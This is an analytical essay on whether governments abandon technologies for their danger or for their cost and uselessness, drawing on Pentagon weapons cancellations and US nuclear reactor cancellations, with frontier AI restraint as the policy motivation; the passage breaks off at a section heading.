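# Whether states abandon technologies because they are dangerous or because they are costly and useless

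## What it means to abandon a technology, and how to tell why

A state abandons a technology when it ends a program it had promoted or stops using the technology. Governments have done this with aircraft, reactors, weapons and computer systems, often after years of spending. In *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014) write that abandonment is more common than one would expect, and that scholars of innovation have mostly studied how technologies arise and spread and know little about how they end.

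Many of the dangerous technologies that states gave up were also over budget, ineffective or no longer needed, so the danger may have had little to do with the decision. One view is that danger has sometimes been enough by itself to end a state program. Another is that danger mattered only when the technology was already costly or useless, and that states kept the dangerous technologies they needed. Which view is right matters for current proposals to hold back frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments and firms expect these models to be very useful.

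*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, supports the view that danger can be enough reason to abandon a technology. It lists cases in which the group thinks worry about harm to others overcame a strong incentive to go ahead. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, come closer to the opposite view. After surveying attempts at arms control from antiquity onward, they conclude that a weapon's military value matters more than anything else to whether states want to restrict it, and that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But they also think it is too simple to say that states can never ban a weapon with military value.

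### Abandonment and its possible grounds

*Killing the coal*, a study of how governments end the use of coal, distinguishes the passive fading out of a technology from the active effort to phase it out, which can range from restriction and reduction to an outright ban. Abandonment here means the far end of that active range, so a state that pauses, shrinks or repairs a program has not abandoned it. The boundary is not always clear. Stegmaier and colleagues mention the insecticide DDT, which the Stockholm Convention bans worldwide in agriculture but still allows against disease-carrying insects, so calling DDT abandoned requires specifying the use. Restraint is a broader idea that covers any actor holding back from a technology it could pursue and has some incentive to pursue, whether or not it ever started.

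Cost and uselessness are two of the three recurring grounds for abandoning a technology. Cost is what the sponsor must pay to develop, build and run the technology. Uselessness means that the technology does not work well enough, has lost its purpose, or does worse than a substitute. Technologies often become useless because they lose their mission, either because the state has dropped the task for which it began the program or because it performs that task by other means. For example, a bomber that flies well may have no mission once missiles can carry the bombs.

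The remaining ground is hazard, the harm that a technology may do, and it matters who is at risk. Hazards to operators affect people such as test pilots and reactor crews, while hazards to the public affect people such as those who live downwind of a reactor. Harm through misuse or spread can occur even when the technology works as designed, because a terrorist group or a rival state has acquired it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made finer distinctions in *Normal Accidents* (1984), his study of high-risk systems. According to a *Book Review* of that work, he divided the victims of accidents into operators, users such as ship's passengers, innocent bystanders, and fetuses and future generations. Users fit best with operators, since both accept some of the risk in return for something, while bystanders and future generations belong with the public. Perrow's scheme leaves out misuse because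 he was classifying accidents.

These distinctions matter because a government can hardly overlook the deaths of its own pilots, but can more easily overlook harm that falls abroad or on people not yet born. AI Impacts accounts for this in its definition of a resisted technological temptation, which requires that the feared harm would not soon have fallen on the decision-maker.

### Stated reasons, deciding reasons and triggers

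The stated reason for a decision is the one decision-makers gave in public. The deciding reason is a factor without which the program would have continued. These can differ, since a minister may cite safety rather than admit to waste, or the reverse. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, warned that the reasons American utilities cited for cancelling reactors were not necessarily the causes. It checked each reason against industry-wide data and asked whether that reason alone would have justified cancelling a plant.

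A trigger is an event, such as an accident, that affects when a decision is made but isn't enough to cause it. Triggers are hard to tell from deciding reasons because people who already oppose a technology have an incentive to cite its worst accidents. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that opponents of nuclear power often cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster. AI Impacts thinks the disaster may have both changed the course of the technology and given existing opponents a memorable example, but could not work out how much each contributed.

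According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test in Anglo-American courts is the "but-for" test, under which a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The definition of a deciding reason applies the same test to governments. The test works well when several factors were each necessary and only together sufficient, but it fails under overdetermination, where two or more factors would each have been enough. Suppose two people independently set fires, and either fire would have burned the house down. Under the test, neither person caused the loss, because removing just one fire would not have saved the house, yet courts hold both liable.

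Historians face the same difficulty with a program that was both ruinously expensive and intolerably dangerous. The state would have cancelled it for either reason alone, so neither factor is a deciding reason, though it would be odd to conclude that neither had any force. The encyclopedia also describes cases with three factors, any two of which suffice. A program might survive a high price, poor performance or a bad safety record alone, but not any two together. If it had all three, no single factor was necessary for its cancellation. In cases of pre-emption, one sufficient cause acts before another can, as when a finance ministry cancels a reactor a year before a safety review that would have closed it.

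Two counterfactual questions help to sort such cases:

- The safe-version question: would the program have ended had it been safe, but equally costly and useless?
- The useful-version question: would it have ended had it been equally dangerous, but cheap and useful?

| Safe version would have ended? | Useful version would have ended? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cost or uselessness was enough; danger was not needed |
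| No | Yes | Danger was enough and was needed |
| Yes | Yes | Overdetermination |
| No | No | Danger and the other faults were enough only together |

We can separate the rival answers by asking whether the state would have abandoned a useful and affordable version of the technology. If danger can end a program by itself, states would have abandoned some of these versions, but if danger counts only against weak programs, they would have abandoned none. In some cases, danger ended a program only in combination with its cost or uselessness. This is what we would expect if danger can end only weak programs, though such cases are easy to misread because danger made a real difference in them.

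### A simple rule for stopping

Suppose that a state stops a program when

B − C − wH < 0

where B is the benefit it expects from going on, C is the cost, H is the expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability), and w is the weight the state gives that harm. At w = 1 the state counts the harm in full. At w = 0 it ignores it.

Suppose B = 10, C = 6, H = 5 and w = 1, which are illustrative numbers that do not describe any real program. The sum is 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, so the state stops. If the technology were safe, the sum would be 10 − 6 = 4. If it were free but just as dangerous, the sum would be 10 − 5 = 5. The state would continue in either case, so neither the cost nor the hazard alone is enough to make it stop.

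If B rises to 100 and everything else stays the same, the sum is 89, so the program is far from ending. Expected harm would have to exceed 94 to end it, compared with 4 when B was 10. In general, the harm must exceed (B − C)/w, so a low weight raises the threshold further. A state that gives the harm a tenth of its full weight would tolerate anything up to 940.

The useful-version question is also imprecise, because usefulness comes in degrees. Take a failing program with B = 4, C = 6, H = 15 and w = 1. A safe version still ends, at −2. A version that costs 1 and delivers a benefit of 10 also ends, at −6, so the case is overdetermined. But a version that delivers 100 at the same cost continues, at 84. A historical case can therefore show that danger was enough to outweigh a particular benefit, but not that it would outweigh any benefit.

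C should include only money that the state has yet to spend. The Energy Information Administration defines a reactor's abandonment cost as what its owners would have saved by never starting the project, but most of that money has already been spent and can't be recovered. Contract penalties and the cost of shutting down the site are different because they result from the decision to stop. When they are large, a state may rationally continue a program whose sum is slightly below zero.

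B is harder to determine, and much of the disagreement about past cases depends on it. One difficulty is that a technology can be worth a great deal to a country but rather little to whoever decides its fate, in which case a little fear is enough to stop it. AI Impacts points out that much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would be better public health, spread thinly over many people, and that no single actor could easily capture it. It calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its own cases show strong resistance to temptation.

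Substitutes also reduce B, because B is a technology's advantage over the next best option. When the European Union began to phase out incandescent light bulbs in 2009, they were still the most common lamps in homes, but efficient replacements were already on sale. Stegmaier and colleagues report that the low cost of the change and support from both industry and environmentalists helped such bans spread.

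Rivals can instead raise B, the benefit of continuing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, starts from the objection that a government which restrains its own industry may lose its technological lead to a foreign program. B then includes not falling behind, and it shrinks if the rival verifiably stops too. Two states might each refuse to stop alone but be willing to stop together, even if neither changes its view of how dangerous the technology is.

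A large enough possible harm can outweigh even a large benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who must decide whether to develop transformative AI. In the model, a planner who is moderately averse to risk, discounts the future at 3% a year and expects the technology to raise economic growth to 30% a year should go ahead only if the one-off risk of human extinction is below 0.28%. Real governments are not benevolent planners, and one that gave less weight to foreigners or later generations would accept a higher risk.

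Political motives are harder to fit into the rule. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1982) names three rationales for ending public programs: saving money, inefficiency and political ideology. He judges ideology the most important and does not list danger. Ideology can fit the rule only by changing what a government counts as a benefit or how heavily it weighs a harm. Public feeling about a harm may also have little to do with its expected size. In a survey experiment on military strikes, Allison and Herzog found that respondents often preferred an attack with a more accepted type of weapon, such as a conventional one, even when a less accepted type would have been more effective or less lethal.

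### Hazard turned into cost

Danger often raises the sponsor's costs through safety rules, licensing delays, litigation or insurance. In the rule, this moves part of the harm from wH to C, so even a sponsor indifferent to the harm has to count it.

If regulators demanded safeguards for the earlier program with B = 10, C = 6 and H = 5, and these cost 5 and cut the expected harm to 1, the sum would be 10 − 11 − 1 = −2. A version that had been safe from the start would not have needed the safeguards and would have survived, at 10 − 6 = 4. An auditor would still conclude that the program failed on cost alone, because 10 − 11 is already negative. The safe-version question therefore has to remove the cost of the safeguards along with the danger. This is difficult in practice because some of that cost may come from slow or clumsy regulation. The Energy Information Administration similarly held that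 changing regulations were not a sufficient reason to cancel an American reactor, but could create one by adding delay and construction cost.

A useful program can absorb such a bill. With B at 100, the same safeguards leave a sum of 88.

The transfer can also go the other way, with a sponsor saving money by leaving others with more risk. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading the currencies in which it collected premiums than by judging risks well. It cut its property inspectors and took on riskier properties. Its trading profits more than covered the extra losses, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

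### Why cancelled programs are not enough

To learn why states abandon technologies, researchers need to compare cancelled programs with programs that continued. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) explains that studying only cases with the outcome of interest provides half the information needed, because the features those cases share may be just as common where the outcome did not occur.

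Geddes's main example is economic growth. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all of them kept tight control over labor. Many concluded that repressing labor helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but only 7% across a much wider set of developing countries, where the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labor about as often as fast-growing ones. She cautioned that so simple a test could remove the evidence for the theory but could not disprove it.

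Perrow's entry criticizes accident investigations for the same reason. When investigators find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant, they blame the accident on them, and nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and ran without trouble.

The problem is worse with technologies. If states follow anything like the rule above, they mostly keep dangerous programs that have large benefits, so those programs rarely appear in a collection of cancellations. The dangerous programs that do appear will tend to have small benefits. Because danger and uselessness will so often occur together, researchers can learn almost nothing from the collection about how danger affects whether states keep a useful technology. To learn that, they need to study the dangerous technologies that states kept.

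A single well-documented case of a useful program cancelled because it was dangerous would refute the claim that danger never ends a useful program. An estimate of how often this happens depends on which programs are compared. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls*, a reply to critics of qualitative research, argues that disputes over selection bias often stem from disagreement about the proper frame of comparison. The most informative comparisons for isolating the effect of danger are between programs that have similar cost and usefulness but differ in how dangerous they are. If no such programs can be found, one can compare states that faced the same danger but differed in how much they needed the technology.

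## Why state programs are hard to stop, and what ends American weapons programs

Governments often continue programs long after the costs and harms outweigh the benefits, and economists, political scientists and management researchers have tried to explain why. Their theories also differ on what finally ends a program. The US Department of Defense has cancelled enough weapons to test parts of these theories.

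### Why failing programs survive

In American politics, a pork barrel is public spending that legislators steer toward their own districts to win votes. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) applied the idea to federal programs for developing commercial technology, with case histories of six: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the breeder reactor, photovoltaic cells and synthetic fuels.

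Noll (2003) argues in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* that economic waste does not by itself lead to political action, because officials respond to organized groups that stand to gain or lose. Once a program is under way, its contractors and workers form such a group, since they would lose jobs and investments if it were canceled. Noll concludes that a poorly performing program is harder to cancel when the government pays for it than when a private firm does.

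Spreading the contracts across many districts strengthens this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a program costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to the country, and that its managers place the work in 250 of the 435 congressional districts. Each of those districts receives an average of $40 million in contracts and about $14 million of the national benefit, and pays about $23 million in taxes. A representative who counts contract money as pure gain sees a local profit of about $31 million, and 250 votes make a majority. If the cost then rises to $15 billion, the local profit grows to about $39 million, so the overrun can increase support for the program, because those districts receive all of the extra money and pay only part of it.

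Cohen told Michaud, in *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that four of the six programs were failures. She called them failures because officials had not changed course after learning that the technology probably would not work, not because the programs had failed to pay off commercially. The communications satellites had paid off handsomely, and she counted photovoltaics as a technical success that had not yet produced a large industry. Her main example of failure was the Clinch River breeder reactor, which had subcontractors all over the country. The government kept trying to build it for eight years after the rationale for it had disappeared.

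Under this theory, governments do cancel technology programs, but not necessarily the bad ones. According to Noll, work on broadcast satellites and photovoltaic cells had begun well, but the government ended it too early because the new technologies were starting to hurt some firms. Programs also lose support when political interest fades. Cohen recalled that once the price of oil dropped, energy stopped being a pressing political issue and funding for alternatives collapsed. She thought scientists had learned to protect themselves by proposing projects too big to cut easily.

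Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, quotes the book's overall conclusion that politics has kept the United States from ever having an effective and coherent program of commercial research. Six case histories are weak evidence for so broad a claim, but there is some statistical evidence for the mechanism. After the Democrats won control of Congress in 2006, federal agencies began to give larger contracts to Democratic districts, according to *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*. The shift was greater at agencies whose programs had scored poorly in the Bush administration's performance reviews, as one would expect if agencies use contracts to protect vulnerable programs.

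Political scientists who study policy termination, the deliberate ending of public programs, put more weight on beliefs. DeLeon judged ideology a more important reason for ending programs than saving money or inefficiency. On this view, a program may survive years of bad evaluations and then end soon after an election, even though nobody has learned anything new about its cost. The theory is weak because "ideology" is so loosely defined that it can explain almost any cancellation after the fact.

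A psychological explanation is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023) review this research in *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*. People who chose a project want to justify the choice and avoid admitting failure, and they treat the money already spent as a reason to spend more. The review cites Amsterdam's North–South metro line, where leaks into the excavation affected roads, railways and buildings, and the authorities evacuated residents. Politicians paused the work because of the danger to the public and debated ending it, but decided that they had already committed too much to stop.

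Other forces in the review push toward stopping, including better uses for the money, reluctance to renew a budget, changes within the organization, and limits that decision-makers announced in advance. Announced limits and expiring budgets force a decision that officials might otherwise put off.

Juarez Cornelio and colleagues studied what reverses escalation by examining 30 infrastructure projects, 18 of them nuclear plants, that their sponsors ended during construction. They used news reports, official websites and industry publications to assign three causes to each project. Social or political opposition was a cause in all 30 cases and the leading cause in 17. Financial distress was a cause in 26, and technological causes played a part in only two. Most projects declined gradually, but an outside shock, such as a change of government, ended some quickly.

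China abandoned the Xiaonanhai Dam gradually. Construction began in 2012, although the dam threatened more than 70 species of fish and would have cost about three times as much per megawatt as similar projects. The environment ministry then barred such projects from the protected stretch of the river, and the dam was cancelled in 2016. Perhaps either the threat to fish or the high cost would have been enough to end the project.

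These cases reveal little about danger in general, because the classification has no category for it. Fear of a nuclear plant could count as social opposition, as a regulatory problem or, after an accident elsewhere, as an event outside anyone's control. Because all 30 projects were abandoned, the study also cannot show whether political opposition was rarer among completed projects.

The theories mostly concern money and politics, so the predictions about danger below are extrapolations. The prediction about shrinking budgets is also an inference, from the pork-barrel theory. Legislators can support one another's programs when money is plentiful, but as budgets shrink, each program threatens the others' funding.

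| Theory | What ends a program | Effect of an overrun | Effect of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pork barrel | Shrinking budgets, fading political interest, or organized losers | Weak, and sometimes helpful to the program | Weak, unless the people at risk organize |
| Policy termination | New officials with different beliefs | Weak, unless beliefs change too | Strong if a governing party takes up the cause |
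| Escalation of commitment | Limits set in advance, expiring budgets, or an outside shock | Weak at first, then stronger as results worsen | Officials discount it, unless an accident makes that impossible |

### When the Pentagon cancels weapons

All of these theories imply that programs will often survive overruns. *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol 2017) provides a good test. McNicol, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, assembled data on 312 major weapons programs that entered full-scale development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. By 2016 the government had cancelled 58 of them, or 19%.

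McNicol counted a program as cancelled if it never produced a complete, usable unit, or if it used every such unit only for testing and development. This definition is narrower than abandonment, because it excludes weapons that the armed forces used and later gave up, as well as programs that ended early after delivering something. The F-22 does not count as cancelled, for example, although the Air Force bought only 29% of the fighters it originally planned. Of 162 completed programs with data, 24 delivered less than half of the planned quantity, and McNicol found no clear line between these and cancellations.

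Half of the cancellations came within 4.8 years of the start of full-scale development, although one program lasted more than 19 years. The typical cancellation came fairly early, which is some evidence against the strongest versions of the escalation theory, in which officials continue a program until the results are disastrous.

The armed services initiated 21 of the 58 cancellations, the Office of the Secretary of Defense 23, Congress 10 and the White House 4. Congress's small share fits the idea that legislators protect contracts. But McNicol assigned a cancellation to the secretary's office whenever he found no evidence that anyone else had initiated it. He also notes that a service sometimes cancels its own program because it expects the secretary or Congress to cancel it and would rather choose where the money goes.

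The procurement budget fell from 1986 to 1994, when it was about 35% of its 1985 level after inflation. It fell again from 2009 to 2013, when it was about 55% of its 2008 level.

| Fiscal years | Years | Cancellations | Cancellations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1994 and 2009–2013 | 14 | 32 | 2.3 |
| All other years, 1965–2016 | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |

The yearly rate was more than three times as high when budgets were falling. McNicol calculated that if a program faced the same risk of cancellation every year, the probability of 21 or more cancellations in the first period would be 0.003, and the probability of 11 or more in the second would be 0.04.

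A budget cut can end even a program that is worth its cost. Suppose the Pentagon has two safe programs, one with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6, and the other with a benefit of 9 and a cost of 3. A budget of 9 pays for both. If the budget falls to 6, the Pentagon can afford only one. The cheaper program has a net gain of 6 instead of 4, so the Pentagon does better to keep it and cancel the more expensive one, even if nothing is wrong with it.

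The budget figures are imperfect evidence. Real procurement funding fell by almost half between 1969 and 1975, but cancellations did not cluster in those years. McNicol argues that much of the earlier increase had paid for munitions and for replacing aircraft lost in Vietnam, so the decline hardly affected new weapons. This is plausible, but it means that the 14 years do not include every steep fall in the budget.

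The end of the Cold War is a more serious complication, because it reduced both the budget and the need for particular weapons. The government cancelled 11 of the 27 programs (41%) that entered full-scale development between 1987 and 1989, compared with an average of 18% for all programs begun when money was tight. McNicol has little doubt that the changed threat was a major factor in ending three nuclear weapons programs that had lost much of their mission: the SRAM II air-launched missile, the Small ICBM, and a plan to base Peacekeeper missiles on trains. He also blames the Reagan administration for starting more programs than future budgets were likely to support.

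Programs that entered development between 2003 and 2009 were canceled unusually often. The only explanation McNicol could readily see was that Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, was more willing than most to cancel programs. This fits the policy-termination view that the people in charge can decide a program's fate, although Gates's tenure overlapped with the second fall in budgets.

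### Overruns explain only a little

Many people assume the Pentagon cancels weapons because they go over budget. McNicol measured overruns by growth in a program's unit cost, its development and procurement costs divided by the number of units. He compared the final figure with the estimate made at the start of full-scale development, after adjusting for inflation and changes in quantity.

| Growth in unit cost | Completed programs | Cancelled programs |
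|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 43 (28%) | 10 (40%) |
| 30% to 50% | 19 (12%) | 0 |
| 0% to 30% | 66 (42%) | 10 (40%) |
| Below the estimate | 28 (18%) | 5 (20%) |
| Total with data | 156 | 25 |

Large overruns were somewhat more common among cancelled programs (40%) than completed ones (28%), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.204). The difference disappears at a threshold of 30%, which 40% of each group exceeded. Among the 43 completed programs with large overruns, costs grew by an average of 93%, and the unit cost at least doubled in nine.

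These shares suggest that a large overrun raises the risk of cancellation, but that most programs with one survive. If the programs with data were typical and 19% of all programs end in cancellation, about 25% of programs whose costs grew by at least 50% would be cancelled, compared with about 16% of the rest.

McNicol warns, however, that his figures understate cost growth in cancelled programs. The final report on such a program seldom gives the projected cost of finishing it, so he had to use the last earlier report that did. This misses any later growth, as well as growth that officials expected but had not yet reported. He could make an estimate for only 25 of the 58 programs. If true cost growth had passed 50% in two more of those 25, the same statistical test would have given a P of about 0.04, which most researchers would call significant. The data therefore show that large overruns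 are not enough to end a program, but they do not rule out an effect.

Changes over time suggest that overruns and cancellations have partly different causes. In 1969 David Packard, then deputy defense secretary, discouraged fixed-price contracts for development and required more work to reduce technical risk before full-scale development. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) found that average growth in unit cost then fell from about 74% to 37%. Yet cancellations did not become rarer. The government cancelled three of the 24 programs begun in the late 1960s and 11 of the 73 begun between 1970 and 1980, though a modest change would be hard to detect with so few programs in the earlier group.

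An overrun may have little effect partly because it often reflects an initial estimate that was too low. McNicol's later report analyzes 45 programs begun when budgets were tight between 1987 and 2002, with average cost growth of 37%. He attributes about 21 percentage points of that growth to unrealistic initial estimates, about 12 to decisions to buy a more capable weapon, and only about four to later mismanagement and outside events. He compares some of these programs to a contract for a Cadillac with only enough funding for a Chevrolet. Officials who expected the higher cost all along learn little from the overrun, and by the time it appears, the program has contractors and workers to defend it.

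President Trump tried to give overruns more weight in his April 2025 executive order on defense acquisition. It told the Pentagon to consider cancelling any major program that was more than 15% over cost or behind schedule, could not meet key performance requirements, or did not fit the defense secretary's priorities. The order did not include danger among its criteria. Such a rule would have put many completed weapons under review, since 62 of McNicol's 156 had cost growth of at least 30%. The comparison is rough because the order uses a program's current baseline, which the Pentagon may have revised upward. Research on escalation recommends announced limits like this one, but officials need only consider cancellation, and the political reasons for keeping a program remain.

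### Root causes of eight failures

Counts of this kind reveal little about what went wrong inside a program. Bogan, Kellermann and Percy (2017), in *Failure is not an Option*, looked for root causes in eight programs that the government cancelled between 2001 and 2016. The three were Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School. They chose programs that had spent more than $2 billion without delivering a complete system, and grouped their problems into four categories:

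| Root cause | Programs affected |
|---|---|
| Technology that matured too slowly, or went ahead before it was ready | 6 of 8 |
| Requirements that had become obsolete | 4 of 8 |
| Intervention by Congress, especially budget cuts | 4 of 8 |
| Skipping an early review of the need and the alternatives | 3 of 8 |

Safety is not one of the four categories. Bogan and colleagues kept only causes that appeared in at least three programs, so they could have left safety out because it was rarer, but they do not name it as a root cause in their accounts of the individual programs either. The only causes outside the four categories were poor management of a weather satellite program shared by three agencies and the decision to develop a Marine Corps landing vehicle in a single step.

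Uselessness, by contrast, is a recurring reason for cancellation. The Pentagon cancelled the Crusader, a 60-ton armored cannon, while it was making adequate technical progress. The only root cause was that the Crusader had lost its mission, since the Army no longer expected to fight Soviet forces in Europe. The Comanche helicopter had also lost its mission, and it was expensive. Its estimated price rose from $8 million to $53 million per aircraft, and its development schedule stretched to 21 years. The Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 meant to shoot down missiles soon after launch, cost more than $5 billion over 14 years and never received approval for full-scale development.

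Congress's role in these cases complicates the pork-barrel theory. In four programs, legislators cut the budget during development, often because progress was slow. Bogan and colleagues argue that these cuts prolonged the work and raised its eventual cost. Legislators may therefore weaken a program but leave its formal cancellation to someone else. That would help explain why Congress initiated so few of the cancellations in McNicol's data.

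The eight cases are weaker evidence about why the government decided to end the programs. Bogan and colleagues did not examine any successful programs, and they acknowledge that the same root causes might appear in those too. Immature technology in particular is common in ambitious weapons. The $2 billion threshold also selects for programs that officials kept going for a long time, so it may exaggerate the importance of slow technical progress. And a root cause such as a skipped review explains how a program got into trouble, but not why the government decided to end it.

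### Where danger could be hidden

Weapons are meant to be dangerous to an enemy, but few of these programs posed an unusual hazard to the American public. When a helicopter or communications satellite fails in development, the main risks are to any crew and to the budget. Neither study recorded how hazardous each program was, so neither can be used to compare dangerous programs with safe ones of similar cost and usefulness. McNicol could not obtain data on technical performance or military importance for a substantial number of programs, although he presumed that both matter a great deal.

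Some dangers may appear in these records as costs, such as the cost of redesigning an aircraft to protect its crew. The studies also miss some early decisions. The programs McNicol studied had all reached full-scale development, so they would not include a weapon that the Pentagon rejected as too dangerous while it was still a design.

Roughly one in five major weapons programs in the data ended before producing anything usable, even though danger to the public was rarely at issue. The end of a hazardous program is therefore weak evidence that the hazard ended it, especially if the program was also losing its budget or its mission at the time.

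McNicol links the end of three nuclear programs to the end of the Cold War. Nuclear missiles are about as dangerous as a technology can be, so a list of dangerous technologies that states gave up could include all three. But the United States had accepted that danger when it began the programs, and it kept other nuclear missiles after they ended. The Soviet threat had changed, and so had the benefit of having more such weapons.

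## Why American utilities cancelled 100 nuclear reactors

Unlike most of the weapons in the Pentagon's records, a nuclear reactor can endanger the American public. Between 1972 and 1982, American utilities cancelled 100 reactors, about 45% of all the nuclear capacity ever ordered in the country. The Energy Information Administration examined the reasons for each cancellation in a 1983 study.

The state made few of these decisions, because utilities owned by private investors were building 88 of the 100 reactors. But the federal government had promoted nuclear power from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also regulated the industry, helped pay for small reactors in the 1950s and then for two commercial-sized ones (Montgomery and Quirk, *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, 1978). The government also owned the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that cancelled four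 reactors in 1982 at a loss of about $1.9 billion.

Utilities weighed much the same things as a state would, but they had less to gain from finishing a reactor. A private firm, for example, earns nothing from making the country less dependent on imported oil. If Noll is right that private firms give up failing projects more readily than governments do, states give up technologies less readily than the utilities' cancellations suggest.

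### The reasons on record

The Energy Information Administration took the reasons for the most expensive cancellations from the written decisions of regulatory commissions, and asked the utilities for the rest. The table gives the agency's counts and its judgment of each reason.

| Reason | Reactors | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 | Sometimes, if the utility would not need the reactor for many years |
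| Trouble raising money | 44 (the only reason for 5) | Yes |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 (never the only reason) | No, but it could add enough cost or delay to justify cancelling |
| Lost cost advantage | 18 (the only reason for 5) | Yes |
| Refusal by a state | 6 | Yes, because the utility might never recover its costs |

The study's summary lists regulation as a reason for cancelling 37 reactors, one fewer than its detailed count. The entries add up to 158 because most of the cancellations had two or more reasons. The four reactors that Toledo Edison cancelled in 1980, for instance, each appear under demand, finance and regulation. The categories also overlap because one problem often caused another. Slower growth in demand reduced a utility's income, which made borrowing harder. A delay in licensing added interest to the cost of a reactor that could barely compete with coal.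 The number of citations therefore can't show which reason mattered most, as the agency acknowledged.

Until 1972 utilities expected peak demand to grow by at least about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade. Then oil prices jumped in 1973, electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) wrote for Congress, reports that growth in demand fell from 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6% between 1973 and 1982. Spare capacity rose from about 21% of peak demand to 33%. Many reactors had in effect become unnecessary before they were finished. TVA's four cancellations come closest to being explained by falling demand alone, since TVA had no trouble raising money and the study lists lower demand forecasts as a reason for all four.

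Private utilities had trouble raising money. They got about 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% in 1980. Over the same period, the share of sampled companies with bond ratings above Baa, the lowest investment grade, fell from 89% to 37%. Reactors were an obvious cut because they cost 30% to 100% more to build than coal plants and took longer. Cancelling was also fairly cheap for the owners, because under the most common arrangement investors bore only about a third of the loss, and customers and taxpayers bore the rest.

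GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors that also covered coal plants, lists similar reasons. It also lists doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, for which the Energy Information Administration had no separate category.

The agency was right to be wary of the reasons given for the cancellations, because some of the people giving them had motives to mislead. Commissions let a utility recover only money it had spent prudently, so managers gained by blaming events outside their control. State officials may have been no more candid. Wisconsin's regulators rejected the Tyrone reactor, citing doubts that the state needed the power, but in the same decision they ordered a study of a coal plant on the site with about as much capacity as the main owner's share of the reactor.

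In 1976 California barred approval of new reactors until there was a solution for nuclear waste. By some accounts, the law ended two planned reactors and helped to end two more. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1981, ruling that it dealt with economics and planning rather than radiation hazards, which only the federal government may regulate. A state that feared reactors therefore had a legal incentive to give economic reasons for restricting them.

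Danger appears directly in only a few entries, usually as a problem with the site. Federal regulators revoked the permit for a reactor at Malibu because of the geology, and found the Perryman site unsuitable because it was too close to hazardous materials and too many people. A utility could in principle build the same reactor elsewhere. Pacific Gas and Electric tried this with two reactors after its first site, in Mendocino, proved unsuitable, but California's law then stopped the project. This is the clearest case on the list of a cancellation caused by worry about the technology itself.

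### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

Orders for new reactors in the United States had collapsed years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the end of American reactor building. In March 1979, part of the core melted in one of the Pennsylvania plant's two reactors. Federal regulators then stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months and required new evacuation plans.

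| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Utilities made 52 of the 100 cancellations before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nate Hultman, puts the share at about 40% because it includes cancellations after 1982. Koomey also points out that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) quotes the Atomic Energy Commission's report for 1974, which blamed falling demand and difficulty raising capital. Utilities had by then postponed 70 reactors, and Davis concludes that the events of 1974, rather than the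 accident, ended the boom.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The accident cannot have caused the earlier collapse in orders, but it could have prevented a recovery or pushed utilities to cancel reactors they would otherwise have finished. Cancellations did rise, from about seven a year between 1972 and 1978 to 12 a year between 1979 and 1982. All 18 cancellations of reactors already under construction came after 1979.

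This change has other explanations. Utilities had already cancelled most of the reactors that existed only on paper, so later cuts had to fall on more advanced projects. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. The accident probably triggered some cancellations and may have been a deciding reason for a few, but these data cannot separate its effect from that of high interest rates.

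The timing suggests that the accident was not the main cause, but danger more generally could still have been, because regulators had been adding safety requirements for years. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank AEI, Roger Pielke cites figures showing that the number of federal guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

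### How danger could become cost

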